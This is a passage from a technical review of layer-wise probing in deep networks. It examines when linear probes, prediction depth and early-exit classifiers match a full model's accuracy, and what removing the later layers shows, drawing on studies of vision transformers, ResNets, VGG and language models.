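Effective depth doesn't fully carry over to vision transformers, which process image patches much as a language model processes tokens. In *Leveraging Intermediate Neural Collapse with Simplex ETFs for Efficient Deep Neural Networks*, Liu (2024) trained vision transformers of one to four blocks on Fashion-MNIST. Their effective depth was always one more than the number of blocks. A five-layer MLP on the same data had an effective depth of 4. Liu's transformers were very small, and larger ones may behave differently.

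### Coarse and fine labels

A network can have an early matching layer for broad categories but not for narrow ones. In *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, a thesis completed in 2022, Doimo (2025) probed a ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet, using 90,000 pictures from 300 classes. Doimo fitted the probes on five-sixths of the pictures and tested them on the rest. Accuracy on the 300 classes reached its maximum only at the end of the network, after layer 151. When the probes only had to tell animals from objects in the same pictures, accuracy levelled off around layer 124.

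The 300 classes separate in the last 28 layers, though the animal-or-object curve alone might have made those layers look redundant. Doimo also counted how many of each picture's 30 nearest neighbours in the activations shared its class. On average, 20 per cent did at layer 145, 50 per cent at layer 148 and 70 per cent at layer 151. The probe curve rose almost steadily through the network, with little sign of this abrupt change.

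In a vision transformer larger than Liu's, also trained on ImageNet, the 300-class probe levelled off around block 18 and the animal-or-object probe around block 11. Even the 300-class probe levelled off before the last block, so late matching isn't universal among ImageNet models.

The classes of CIFAR-10, such as cat and lorry, are broad too, which may help explain why probes do so well on them so early. One could defend the inference by judging a network only on the labels it was trained to predict, which for a CIFAR-10 network are the broad ones. That is reasonable, but it also means that a plateau on broad labels is weak evidence about a network trained to make finer distinctions.

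Probe accuracy can fall again in the later layers when the label isn't part of the training task. *From Edges to Depth* (2026) uses linear probes on the activations of a twelve-layer vision transformer to estimate how far surfaces in a picture are from the camera. The average error was lowest at layer 8, at 0.875 metres, and rose to 0.99 metres at layer 12. Probes on an untrained transformer had an error of about 1.07 metres, so more than half of the improvement from training seen at layer 8 was lost by layer 12.

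Training without class labels can also move the best layer away from the end. *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models* (2026) compares probes that classify textures from an early, a middle and a late layer of several vision models. The late layer's probe was the most accurate in every model except iGPT, where the middle layer's was. Doimo describes iGPT as a generative model trained without labels, and found that its activations grouped images by class best around the middle. This fits Alain and Bengio's explanation that the pressure towards linear separability comes from the classifier's head.

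### Larger and more recent tests

The early plateau looks less general in tests on more varied images. Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, trained 64 VGGs, ResNets and vision transformers, most of them on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and fitted 8,604 probes to them. In a 17-layer VGG variant trained on ImageNet-100 images shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels, the size of CIFAR images, probe accuracy reached 95 per cent of its final level only at layer 14, compared with layer 7 for VGG-19 on CIFAR-10. The images were the same size, so the harder task is the most likely reason, though the two networks also differ in design.

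Harun and colleagues also applied the tunnel paper's definition to ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet-100. These networks still had a stretch of layers with little gain in accuracy, but it was short. The tunnel covered layers 14 to 17 for 32 × 32 pixel images and layers 15 to 17 for 224 × 224 pixel images.

They object to the 95 per cent rule because it ignores how useful a layer is for other datasets. In the VGG variant, probes trained on other datasets got worse from layer 9, five layers before the 95 per cent threshold was reached. They therefore mark the start of the tunnel at the layer where accuracy on other datasets peaks. By this measure, 39 of the 64 networks had strong tunnels and four had practically none. Training on more classes, larger images, and randomly cropped and flipped copies each weakened the tunnel. Of eight widely used models pretrained on the full ImageNet, only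 the two versions of ResNet-50 had tunnels, and these were weak. Because this measure is based on other datasets, a network without a tunnel could still have a plateau on ImageNet itself.

Most of these comparisons average over all classes, which can hide irregular curves for individual classes. *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations* (2026) reports probes for single ImageNet classes in ConvNeXt, a convolutional network. For one class, accuracy reached 100 per cent early, dropped to 50 per cent for a few layers and later kept jumping back to 50 or 100. The layer with the highest probe accuracy varied by class. Attention-based models tended to change more smoothly from layer to layer.

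Some of this jumpiness may be noise. The probes used ImageNet's validation set, which has only 50 pictures of each class, so a few pictures can change a class's score a lot. If the drops are real, however, a first match for a class in ConvNeXt doesn't mean the class stays linearly readable in later layers. A smooth average curve like the one for ResNet-50 could also hide classes that become readable suddenly and at very different depths.

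## How the choice of probe and threshold moves the first matching layer

The same probe scores can give different first matching layers, depending on how close a probe's accuracy must be to the full model's to count as a match. The scores also depend on the kind of probe, the part of the layer it reads and its training examples.

### Three rules, three layers

Suppose a network with six hidden layers sorts pictures into two equally common classes and gets 92 per cent of them right. Its probes score as follows:

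| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.905 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The main rule in *The Tunnel Effect* requires a probe to reach 95 per cent of the model's accuracy. Here the model's accuracy is 0.92, so the threshold is 0.95 × 0.92 = 0.874, and layer 3 is the first layer whose probe reaches it.

That rule gives credit for guessing, which would score 0.50 on its own. A stricter rule requires 95 per cent of the gain over chance. If c is the accuracy of guessing and A is full-model accuracy, the bar is:

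c + 0.95(A − c) = 0.50 + 0.95 × 0.42 = 0.899

The first match is now layer 4. If the probe has to equal the model, it is layer 5.

With a thousand equally common classes, random guessing scores 0.001 and the two percentage rules give nearly the same threshold, but they can differ widely when the classes are unbalanced. If nine in ten pictures belonged to one class, a probe that ignored the activations and always predicted that class would score 0.90 and pass the 0.874 threshold at layer 1. In that case, c should be the score of the best constant prediction.

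Raising the percentage from 95 to 98 also moves the match, from layer 3 to layer 4 in this example and from layer 20 to layer 29 in ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10. Other researchers use a fixed level that doesn't depend on the model's accuracy. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) defines the onset layer of a two-way probe as the first layer where the probe scores at least 0.6, which would be layer 2 here.

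### Sampling error

Suppose the test set has 1,000 pictures. The standard error, which is the typical sampling error in a measured accuracy p on n pictures, is:

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

The standard error is 0.0093 for the probe at layer 4 and 0.0086 for the model. If the two scores came from separate sets of 1,000 pictures, the standard error of their difference would be √(0.0093² + 0.0086²), or about 0.013. The measured gap of 0.015 is only 1.2 times that, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.010 to 0.040, so we could not say whether layer 4 matches the model. Each set would need about 2,800 pictures for a gap of 0.015 to equal two standard errors.

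Researchers normally score the probe and the model on the same pictures, which can make the comparison more precise, because only the pictures that one gets right and the other gets wrong affect the gap in accuracy. If the model alone is right on 20 pictures and the probe alone on five, the standard error is 0.005 and the gap is clear. If the counts are 60 and 45, the standard error is 0.010 and the gap is still doubtful. The two accuracies are the same in both cases, so readers can't tell whether the gap is clear if a paper reports only accuracies.

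The first matching layer is especially sensitive to chance when the probe must equal the model's accuracy. Even if the probe at layer 5 is truly as accurate as the model, it will score slightly lower on nearly half of all test sets, and the match will then move to layer 6 or disappear. Chance can also make the match too early, because the rule takes the first layer that passes, and each layer whose true accuracy is just below the threshold could pass by luck.

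### The form of the probe

A nonlinear probe can do some of the computation that the network's next layers would do, so it will often match the model's accuracy at an earlier layer than a linear probe. In the earlier example where the label was the product uv, a probe with a small hidden layer could have predicted the label one layer earlier than a linear probe.

Alain and Bengio write that people repeatedly suggested they use multi-layer probes. They thought this was premature, partly because the fitting problem would no longer be convex. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2022) used a nonlinear probe with 64 hidden units and a ReLU in *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?*, so their layer numbers are not directly comparable with those from linear probes.

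The first matching layer can also differ between two linear probes. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, looked for concepts such as toxicity and truthfulness in two small language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, using two linear directions per layer. The first runs from the average activations of the negative examples to the average of the positive ones. With a cut-off halfway between the averages, this is the nearest-centre rule from the previous section. They measured accuracy with the second direction, which also accounts for how the activations vary within each class. When the classes form long diagonal clusters, this correction can raise accuracy from poor to good. Someone who fitted only the simpler probe might therefore find the first match at a later layer.

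### What the probe reads and learns from

In Inception v3, 13 of the 17 layers that Alain and Bengio probed had more than 100,000 values, so their random samples of 1,000 covered less than 1 per cent of each of those layers. Sampling was reasonable because a probe with too many inputs can overfit.

Whether a probe has too many inputs depends on the size of its training set. A linear probe with d inputs can perfectly separate up to d + 1 examples into two classes, even if the labels are random, unless the examples are arranged in some special way. A linear probe trained on 1,000 pictures from two classes could therefore fit any labels perfectly using the 2,048 averaged numbers after ResNet-50's last block, but generally not using the 256 after its first. Its held-out score after the last block might then be much lower than it would be with a larger training set. In a network that widens with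 depth, too few training examples could make the first match appear at a later layer or not at all.

Reblitz-Richardson's results illustrate how unstable small probes can be. One probe for the language model OLMo-2 1B was trained on 160 pairs of sentences. Across four different splits into training and test pairs, average accuracy passed 0.70 as early as step 4,000 of the model's training and as late as step 7,000.

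Language-model probes also require a choice of token position. Reblitz-Richardson averaged the activations over the whole sentence, which can make word order harder to recover. Probes that had to distinguish grammatical sentences from scrambled ones levelled off at about 0.77, compared with 0.96 or more when a single word gave the answer away. Reblitz-Richardson leaves open whether the model or the averaging sets this limit. If the averaging sets it, no layer would pass a higher threshold, and the lack of a match would not be evidence about the model.

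Palit and colleagues probed only the last token. At layer 15 of Gemma-2-2B, their probe for multi-step reasoning gave every test prompt a negative score, and they suggest that the signal is absent at that token. It could still be present at another token.

Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, studied how the language model OpenCoder-1.5B represents elements of Python code, and read each element at its first token. The word "for" on an indented line is a different token from "for" at the start of a line, and the model's initial vectors for the two are as unrelated as those of a random pair of tokens. A probe fitted to one kind of loop might fail on the other just because the token had changed. Wilam therefore kept only the 169 of 188 elements for which at least 80 per cent of the prompts had the same token at the position read.

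### Random labels, input-only baselines and untrained networks

A good probe score can have sources other than what the network learned, and researchers use different controls to rule them out.

The probe may have learned the task by itself. Kunz and Kuhlmann cite Hewitt and Liang (2019) among those who prefer simple probes for this reason. Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks, in which each word gets a random label and keeps it wherever it appears. Since the labels have no meaning, a probe can do well only by memorising them. If it does much better on the real task than on the control task, memorisation is unlikely to explain the difference.

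Shuffling the labels across examples is a different check. The probe then can't learn anything that carries over to held-out examples, so it should score at chance, as Wilam's did at 0.50. A higher score would suggest that information had leaked from the training examples into the test. But a chance score doesn't show that the probe is too simple to learn the real task by itself, because even a complex probe should score at chance on shuffled labels.

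An input-only baseline tests whether the answer is easy to predict from the input without the network. Reblitz-Richardson fitted a classifier to weighted word counts, ignoring word order, and compared it with probes on OLMo-2 1B early in training. The probe scores are averages over the model's 16 layers.

| What the probe distinguishes | Accuracy from word counts | Training step at which probes reach 0.70 | Probe accuracy at step 36,000 |
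|---|---|---|---|
| Moral and neutral sentences that differ in one loaded word | 0.86 | 1,000 | 0.960 |
| Positive and negative opinions | 0.80 | 2,000 | 0.976 |
| Moral and immoral acts, judged from context | 0.63 | 5,000 | 0.769 |
| Grammatical and ungrammatical sentences | 0.59 | 6,000 | 0.774 |

The probes succeeded sooner on questions where word counts did better. Success early on, or at an early layer, could therefore mean that the question was easy. To find out whether the probes used more than individual words, Reblitz-Richardson tested them on the third row's sentences, such as lying to one's parents to protect a brother or to humiliate him. Probes on the fully trained model learned from three types of sentence and then classified a fourth type that shared almost none of the words that indicated the answer. They scored 0.848 on average, compared with 0.598 for word counts. This is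 good evidence that the model's processing added information beyond individual words.

Probing an untrained network tests whether a layer needs training to match the full model. In Alain and Bengio's untrained MNIST network, random processing cut probe error from 8 to 2 per cent, so a probe on the random features was 98 per cent accurate. Even if the full model were a perfect digit classifier, the 95 per cent rule would require only 95 per cent accuracy from the probe, and would count this untrained layer as a match.

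Wilam tested whether probes on OpenCoder-1.5B could distinguish a Python element from the same word in another role, such as inside a string or comment. The median probe scored 0.653 on the residual stream of an untrained copy and 0.998 at the first trained checkpoint (a saved copy of the model from partway through training). The untrained copy therefore already gave about 30 per cent of the eventual gain over chance. Training clearly mattered, since no probe on the untrained copy reached 0.99, but without this baseline, readers of a probe curve would attribute the whole gain to training.

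### Forming information and carrying it forward

The residual stream carries forward what earlier layers added, so a probe can be accurate at a layer that didn't produce the information, even when training did create that information.

Kunz and Kuhlmann therefore looked at how much accuracy changes from one layer to the next. The simplest measure is A_k − A_{k−1}, the difference between neighbouring probe scores. It can miss new information if a layer loses old information at the same time, so they also fitted probes to both layers at once:

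gain at layer k = (accuracy from layers k−1 and k together) − A_{k−1}

In the invented example, the simple measure is largest at layer 3, where accuracy rises from 0.62 to 0.88, which is 62 per cent of the total rise. Layer 6 adds nothing to the score, although no layer has higher accuracy.

They applied this to seven 12-layer BERT models, each for a different language. The probes predicted a word's part of speech and the position of its grammatical parent (the word it depends on) or grandparent. The table averages the results over the seven models. Its last column is the percentage of all positive gains that came from layers 1 to 3.

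| What the probe predicts | Layer of highest accuracy | Layer of largest gain | Gains from layers 1–3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, when it is the word's usual one | 3.6 | 2.1 | 76% |
| Part of speech, when it is not | 6.1 | 1.3 | 77% |
| Grammatical parent | 6.1 | 2.1 | 67% |
| Grammatical grandparent | 6.7 | 2.0 | 61% |

Kunz and Kuhlmann compare this with a hand-built language pipeline, where we would say the part-of-speech tagger adds the tags, even if later stages keep them. By that standard, much of the grammatical information belongs several layers earlier than accuracy alone would suggest. But attention also first brings in context at layer 1, so part of that layer's large gain may be information arriving from other positions. Kunz and Kuhlmann allow for this, writing that information "either emerges or becomes accessible" there.

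The results also varied a lot between models. For unusual parts of speech, layer 1 supplied 55 per cent of the gains in the Finnish model and 3 per cent in the Turkish one. Accuracy kept rising for several layers after the one with the largest gain, so the information was not yet complete there. The layer of largest gain is therefore better evidence of where a feature begins to form than of where it is finished, which is what the localisation claim is about.

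Palit and colleagues had a similar aim but used the probe's score, the number it compares with its cut-off, instead of its accuracy. The score measures how far the activations extend in the concept's direction. They chose the layer where the average score of the positive examples rose most steeply, provided that accuracy there was close to its peak. They argue that the most accurate layer may only be retaining a concept that formed much earlier, while the steepest rise shows where the model is building it. In Gemma-2-2B, this method chose layer 14 for truthfulness, layer 15 for reasoning, layer 21 for sentiment and layer 22 for toxicity.

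The model seems unlikely to first build the concept of toxicity at layer 22, because Palit and colleagues found that probes could detect it from early layers. They also traced much of the toxicity score to two features in the first layer that respond to insults and slurs.

One possible explanation is that activations often grow with depth. Reblitz-Richardson found that typical activation size in OLMo-2 1B increased about eightfold from early to late layers. If activations doubled from one layer to the next and nothing else changed, accuracy would stay the same but the average score would double. Palit and colleagues' definition doesn't correct for size, so the steepest rise in score may partly measure this growth.

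The method can also select a layer where the probe is barely better than guessing. For truthfulness in Llama-3.2-1B, it selected layer 1, where the probe's accuracy was 55.2 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

### When every probe is nearly perfect

If nearly every layer scores close to 100 per cent, the first match falls at or near the first layer, and small differences in the scores determine which layer appears best. Midway through training a larger OLMo model with 32 layers, Reblitz-Richardson found that many layers scored about 1.0. Refitting the probes from a different random start changed the best layer, so Reblitz-Richardson says only that it is somewhere in the middle of the network.

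The smaller OLMo model had the same problem across training. Accuracy on the moral-word task averaged 0.942 over the layers at step 4,000 and 0.953 at step 36,000. To find differences that accuracy no longer showed, Reblitz-Richardson added increasing random noise to the activations until the probe's accuracy fell below 0.6. This appeared to separate the layers very well. At step 36,000, late layers tolerated about seven times as much noise as early ones. Average tolerance fell from 18.3 at step 4,000 to 4.7 at step 36,000.

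Most of this was again due to the size of the activations, since a fixed amount of noise disturbs small activations more than large ones. After Reblitz-Richardson rescaled every layer to the same typical size, late layers tolerated only about twice as much noise as early ones, and the average barely changed over the same period (13.8 to 15.0). Reblitz-Richardson doesn't claim that the remaining twofold difference is real. So noise tolerance wasn't a reliable way to rank layers either.

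The noise test did better at comparing different versions of the model. Reblitz-Richardson trained copies of an early checkpoint on fables and fairy tales, on repeated statements such as "Stealing is wrong", or on ordinary prose by Darwin. The best probe accuracies were almost identical, at 0.740, 0.750 and 0.750. With activation size controlled, the copy trained on repeated statements tolerated noise up to 1.37, and the others up to 1.75 and 1.87. The effect is small, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference between the repeated-statements and fables copies runs from 0.01 to 0.91.

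Wilam's probes scored even closer to the maximum. At the trained checkpoints, between 145 and 148 of the 164 probes scored at least 0.99. Probes given the harder task of telling a "for" loop from the "for" inside a list comprehension (a compact way of building a list) still had a median score of 0.999. Wilam concluded that such scores could not be used to rank Python elements, layers or checkpoints, and measured individual neurons instead.

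For each of the model's 147,456 neurons, Wilam took the average activation on prompts where the element played its normal role and subtracted the average on prompts where the same word appeared in another role. Wilam divided this difference by the neuron's ordinary variation to put all the neurons on one scale. Wilam then repeated the measurement with a second set of prompts to see how much the results changed by chance.

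The neurons kept changing long after the probes had reached their maximum accuracy. Early in training, the typical change over 1,000 steps was 8.6 times the difference between the two sets of prompts, and at around step 20,000 it was still 3.6 times that difference. The two uses of "for" also activated clearly different sets of neurons. Only about a quarter of the neurons that responded most strongly to one use were among the strongest for the other, compared with about 87 per cent between the two sets of prompts for the loop alone.

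But these measurements don't give a better matching layer. The neurons that responded most strongly to the loop were spread over all 24 layers. Leaving out the last layer changed which layer had the largest response for 41 per cent of the Python elements, so Wilam compared checkpoints using all the neurons together.

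## Individual predictions behind an equal accuracy

Accuracy is an average over a test set, but the localisation claim is about the features behind an individual prediction. A probe and a network that are each right on 90 per cent of pictures may agree on every picture or differ on as many as one in five. The layer at which a probe first gives the network's answer also varies from picture to picture, and the network sometimes misclassifies a picture that an early probe classified correctly.

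### How much two equally accurate classifiers can disagree

Let p be the network's accuracy and q the probe's. Each picture has only one correct label, so if the two give different answers, at least one of them is wrong. Every disagreement is therefore among the network's errors, which make up 1 − p of the test set, or among the probe's, which make up 1 − q:

disagreement ≤ (1 − p) + (1 − q)

Disagreement reaches this upper limit when the two classifiers never err on the same picture. With p = q = 0.9, the limit is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. The lower limit is |p − q|, because the more accurate classifier must be right, and the other wrong, on at least that share of all pictures. With equal accuracies, the lower limit is zero, reached when both classifiers give the same wrong labels to the same pictures. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey, gives both limits and describes a measure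 that rescales the observed disagreement to the range between them.

A looser threshold raises both the minimum and the maximum possible disagreement. Under the 95 per cent rule, a probe with 85.5 per cent accuracy counts as matching a network with 90 per cent, and they can disagree on anything from 4.5 to 24.5 per cent of pictures. These limits provide very little information when accuracy is low, since two classifiers that both score 59 per cent can disagree on up to 82 per cent of pictures.

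The table shows three ways in which the errors could fall on 100 pictures if both accuracies are 90 per cent.

| Where the errors fall | Both right | Only network right | Only probe right | Both wrong | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the same pictures | 90 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| Independently | 81 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| On different pictures | 80 | 10 | 10 | 0 | −0.11 |

The last column is error consistency, which Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, adapted from a statistic called Cohen's kappa. Let c_obs be the share of pictures that both classifiers get right or both get wrong. If their errors were independent, the expected share would be:

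c_exp = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82

Error consistency is the excess over this, as a fraction of the largest possible excess:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

An overlap of 82 per cent is what two classifiers with unrelated errors would reach by chance. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) makes the same point about comparisons between language models.

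Geirhos and colleagues found that image classifiers tended to get the same pictures wrong, while the overlap between classifiers' errors and people's was little above chance. A probe shares layers with the full network, so one would expect their errors to overlap fairly heavily, but studies need to measure this.

A study that claims a match should therefore report the four counts in the table, how often the probe gives the network's label, and how many of the network's errors the probe repeats with the same wrong label. The last two matter because κ depends only on whether each answer is right. In the first row, κ would still be 1 if the probe and the network gave different wrong labels to all ten pictures.

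Even if the probe and the full model agreed on every prediction, that would not localise the features behind those predictions. In the example of cows and camels, the probe and the network gave the same answer for every familiar picture while using different features. Geirhos and colleagues likewise treat similar errors as necessary but not sufficient for two systems to share a strategy.

### Prediction depth

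One can also look for a separate layer for each picture. Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021) did this in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, using nearest-neighbour probes placed at the input, at points throughout the network and after the final softmax. Each probe classifies a picture by finding the 30 training pictures with the most similar activations at that layer and taking their most common label.

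A picture's prediction depth is the earliest layer whose probe, along with every later probe, gives the network's final answer. Suppose the network's answer is "cat" and the probes, starting at the input (layer 0), give dog, cat, dog, cat, cat, cat. The prediction depth is 3 rather than 1, because the probe at layer 2 gives "dog". Prediction depth compares the probes with the network's own answer, right or wrong, so it is more relevant to localisation than a comparison of accuracies.

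Baldock and colleagues considered linear probes but found that a linear probe after the first convolution could separate all of VGG16's CIFAR-10 training pictures. Nearest-neighbour probes were less accurate until the classes had formed tight clusters, so they will often give a later layer than linear probes would. *L-WISE* (2024) tests whether prediction depth predicts how hard people find a picture. It describes prediction depth as the earliest layer where a linear probe agrees with the model's final prediction, without saying that probes at later layers must also agree.

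Baldock and colleagues trained 250 networks for each combination of three architectures and four datasets, using a random 90 per cent of the training pictures for each network. Average depth increased from Fashion-MNIST to SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which is roughly how a person would rank their difficulty. Within a dataset, confusing or mislabelled examples tended to have higher depths than clear ones. A picture's depth was similar across random starts and architectures, particularly between the two convolutional networks.

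Nearly all the networks gave the same label to a held-out picture with a low prediction depth, but the label for a picture with a high depth often depended on the training run. Networks were also more confident about pictures with low depths. In VGG16 on CIFAR-10, the correlation between depth and the logarithm of the output margin (the gap between the two highest class scores) was −0.70.

Predictions with low depths were more often correct, but some were consistently wrong. Many networks mistook birds flying against a blue sky for aeroplanes, and did so from the early layers.

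Baldock and colleagues say that a prediction is "effectively" determined at its prediction depth. A low depth shows that the picture already lies among pictures with the label the network will give it, whether or not that label is correct, but it doesn't show that the later layers rely on those similarities.

Baldock and colleagues selected 100 pictures that had low depths when they were in the training set and high depths when they were not. The full ResNet18 was right on 25 per cent of these pictures, and the nearest-neighbour probe at layer 4 was right on 98 per cent. The selection strongly favoured pictures that an early probe would get right, because a low depth in training means that early probes already give the picture its training label, which is normally correct. Nobody could make the same selection among new, unlabelled pictures, so the result does not show that stopping early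 would improve accuracy on them.

### Right early, wrong at the end

In *Shallow-Deep Networks*, Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2018) followed individual predictions using internal classifiers. They attached six of these small classifiers to hidden layers in each network, at the points where it had done about 15, 30, 45, 60, 75 and 90 per cent of its computation. Each one pools the activations, summarising neighbouring positions to reduce their size, and then applies one linear layer. In their main example, they froze the network and trained only the internal classifiers, which were therefore linear probes apart from the pooling.

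That example was a VGG-16 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small pictures in 200 classes. The network got 59 per cent of the test pictures right. The table groups the pictures by the first classifier that classifies them correctly, and both columns give percentages of the whole test set.

| First classifier to be right | Pictures | Of which the full network got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Internal 1 | 24% | 3% |
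| Internal 2 | 15% | 4% |
| Internal 3 | 14% | 3% |
| Internal 4 | 6% | 2% |
| Internal 5 | 8% | 3% |
| Internal 6 | 4% | 1% |
| Final | 4% | 0% |
| None | 25% | 25% |

The network classified 59 per cent of the pictures correctly. This included 55 per cent that an internal classifier had already got right, so a simple readout of an earlier layer would have been enough for most correct predictions. Only the other 4 per cent needed the final classifier. Kaya and colleagues found that 95 per cent of pictures did not need the full depth on CIFAR-10, 81 per cent on CIFAR-100 and 69 per cent on Tiny ImageNet.

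The errors are harder to reconcile with localisation. Out of every 100 pictures, the network got 41 wrong, and an internal classifier had been right on 16 of those. Kaya and colleagues call this the destructive effect of "overthinking", and found it in up to about half of a network's errors. The internal classifier's correct answer on these pictures can't explain why the network gave a wrong one.

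The sixth internal classifier and the full network had similar average accuracy, at 59.3 and 58.6 per cent, but they differed on individual pictures. For 4 per cent of the pictures, the final classifier was the first to be right, and for at least 1 per cent, the sixth was right and the final one was wrong.

If a picture counts as correctly classified whenever any of the seven classifiers is right, the score rises from 59 to 75 per cent. This overstates what early layers could contribute, because seven attempts give more chances to be right by luck. Seven independent random guesses among ten classes would include the correct one 52 per cent of the time. With 200 classes, this falls to 3.4 per cent, but guesses between a few similar classes would succeed more often.

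Luck is unlikely to explain every case. Kaya and colleagues found 46 pictures that only the first internal classifier labelled correctly. For some of these, they compared which parts of the picture influenced the first and final classifiers. The first classifier correctly labelled a partly peeled banana by relying on its overall shape, while the final classifier relied on details such as the exposed top and labelled it "ice cream". Kaya and colleagues suggest that later layers can pick up fine details that are irrelevant to the correct class.

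They also tested a VGG-16 with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that an attacker had trained into it. A small white square in the corner of a picture made the network classify it as a dog. Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures was still 92 per cent. On pictures with the square, the fourth internal classifier was right 87 per cent of the time, the fifth 76, the sixth 38 and the full network 12. The attack therefore overrode the correct class in the later layers, and looking for the first layer to match the full network's accuracy on ordinary pictures could easily have missed this.

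Correct answers can also disappear and return. *Towards Anytime Classification in Early-Exit Architectures by Enforcing Conditional Monotonicity* (Jazbec, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) studied MSDNet, an image classifier designed to be able to stop and give an answer at any of several exits. Its accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose at every exit, but it misclassified about 30 per cent of test pictures at some exit after classifying them correctly at an earlier one. For one picture, the probability of the correct class was about 75 per cent at the second exit, near zero at the fourth, about 80 per cent at the fifth and sixth, and near zero at the last. MSDNet learns all its exits together with the rest of the network, so these figures don't describe probes on a frozen classifier.

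### One exit for every input

A single layer chosen for a whole dataset is too late for some inputs and too early for others. In Kaya and colleagues' VGG-16, the sixth internal classifier matches the full network's accuracy after about 90 per cent of the computation. The first internal classifier, after about 15 per cent, already got 24 per cent of the pictures right. Another 4 per cent of the pictures needed the final classifier.

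Early-exit methods try to avoid this by choosing a layer for each input. *Improving Prediction Certainty Estimation for Reliable Early Exiting via Null Space Projection* (2025) measures how often a method stops when the early answer is wrong (the premature exiting rate) and how often it continues when the early answer is right (the delayed exiting rate).

The correct label is unknown when the model is in use, so Kaya and colleagues stopped as soon as the probability of the predicted class passed a threshold. With the frozen VGG-16 on Tiny ImageNet, this cut computation by a quarter and lowered accuracy only from 58.6 to 58.5 per cent. When they limited computation to half the original amount, accuracy fell to 44.2 per cent. If they had known the label and could have stopped at the first correct answer, they would have cut computation by 43 per cent with no loss of accuracy.

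Confidence is an imperfect guide to whether an early answer is correct. When the internal classifiers were right but the network's final answer was wrong, the classifiers had given the correct answer an average probability of only about 0.3, compared with about 0.6 for other correct answers. These pictures therefore tended to continue past the early exits. Early layers can also be confidently wrong. *Beyond Greedy Exits* (2025) reports that at layer 4, BERT-large, a 24-layer language model, gave the wrong class a probability above 0.7 on about 12 per cent of examples in a two-way task.

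### Recent models

Gong, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Depth Help?*, studied TabPFN-3, a 24-layer transformer that reads labelled rows of a table and classifies new ones without further training. They applied the model's own decoder at every layer, on 272 datasets, and recorded when each prediction settled on its final class. About 72 per cent reached their final class by layer 9 and kept it. Another 16 per cent left their final class for a while and returned, and most of the rest reached it only in the middle or late layers.

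A single accuracy threshold would miss much of this. When Gong and colleagues fitted a separate readout to each layer, average accuracy on 72 of the datasets was 82.2 per cent at layer 2 and 85.6 at the last layer. The ratio is 0.96, so the 95 per cent rule would put the match no later than layer 2. But more than a quarter of predictions had not settled early, and rows that were hard to assign to a class gained more from the later layers than clear ones. (Some of the switching may be due to the decoder, which the developers trained for the last layer.)

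The layer also depends on what the model has learned. Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, applied a vision transformer's own classification head at every layer and recorded the first layer where the correct class ranked top. After further training on blurred or noisy pictures, the model reached this point at an earlier layer on new pictures with the same kind of damage. A late layer may therefore reflect a lack of similar training examples as well as the difficulty of the picture.

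The evidence for language models is mixed. *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (2025) found that stopping early often beat the full model when the prompt contained harmful context, so later layers can lose correct answers there too. In *FREE* (2025), the accuracy of a model that answers questions about pictures rose at first and then dipped at the middle exits. But in *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, Wei, Du and colleagues (2026) found that six models could skip at most about 7 per cent of their layers if the loss of accuracy was kept within 5 per cent, even when the exit rule was given the similarity between each layer's output and the final one. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) found no evidence that harder problems led to deeper computation, so the link between depth and difficulty in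 image classifiers may not hold for language models.

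## Removing, resetting and replacing the later layers of image classifiers

Probes and early exits leave the trained network unchanged, so to test the claim that the later layers are not essential, researchers have to alter those layers and measure the effect on accuracy. At least five different alterations have been described as showing that "the later layers are redundant", and the same network's later layers can appear redundant under some of them but not others.

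| Alteration | What a small loss of accuracy would show |
|---|---|
| Cut the later layers and keep the old head | The trained network can do without them |
| Cut the later layers and train a new head | A linear readout of the earlier layer is enough |
| Reset the later layers to their weights before training | The network does not need what those layers learned |
| Swap in the later layers of another network | Their work is not specific to this network or its task |
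| Train a shorter network from scratch | The task does not need the extra depth |

Only removing the later layers while keeping the original head tests the strict claim that those layers are not essential. If the model still gave the same answers, that would also support localisation, because the head would be getting them from features already present at the earlier layer. A drop in accuracy would be harder to interpret, since the later layers may only have been moving the class signal to where the head can use it.

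Often the old head doesn't fit the output of an earlier layer, as in Guo and colleagues' advertising model. VGG-19's probe accuracy on CIFAR-10 levels off at layer 7, which has 256 channels, while its last convolutional layers have 512. *The Tunnel Effect* recommends leaving out the tunnel at prediction time to save computation. This can work, but only with a new head, and the evidence that it works is the probe curve.

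### The tunnel in VGG-19

Masarczyk and colleagues carried out the other three alterations on VGG-19 and CIFAR-10. As noted earlier, resetting the tunnel badly damaged accuracy, even though its weights had moved much less in training than the extractor's. (The paper gives no figure for the loss.)

Small changes in weights can greatly change activations. Within the first 75 training steps, the numerical rank of the deeper layers' activations fell to about the number of classes and stayed there. Masarczyk and colleagues offer this as a partial explanation, but leave open how it relates to linear separability.

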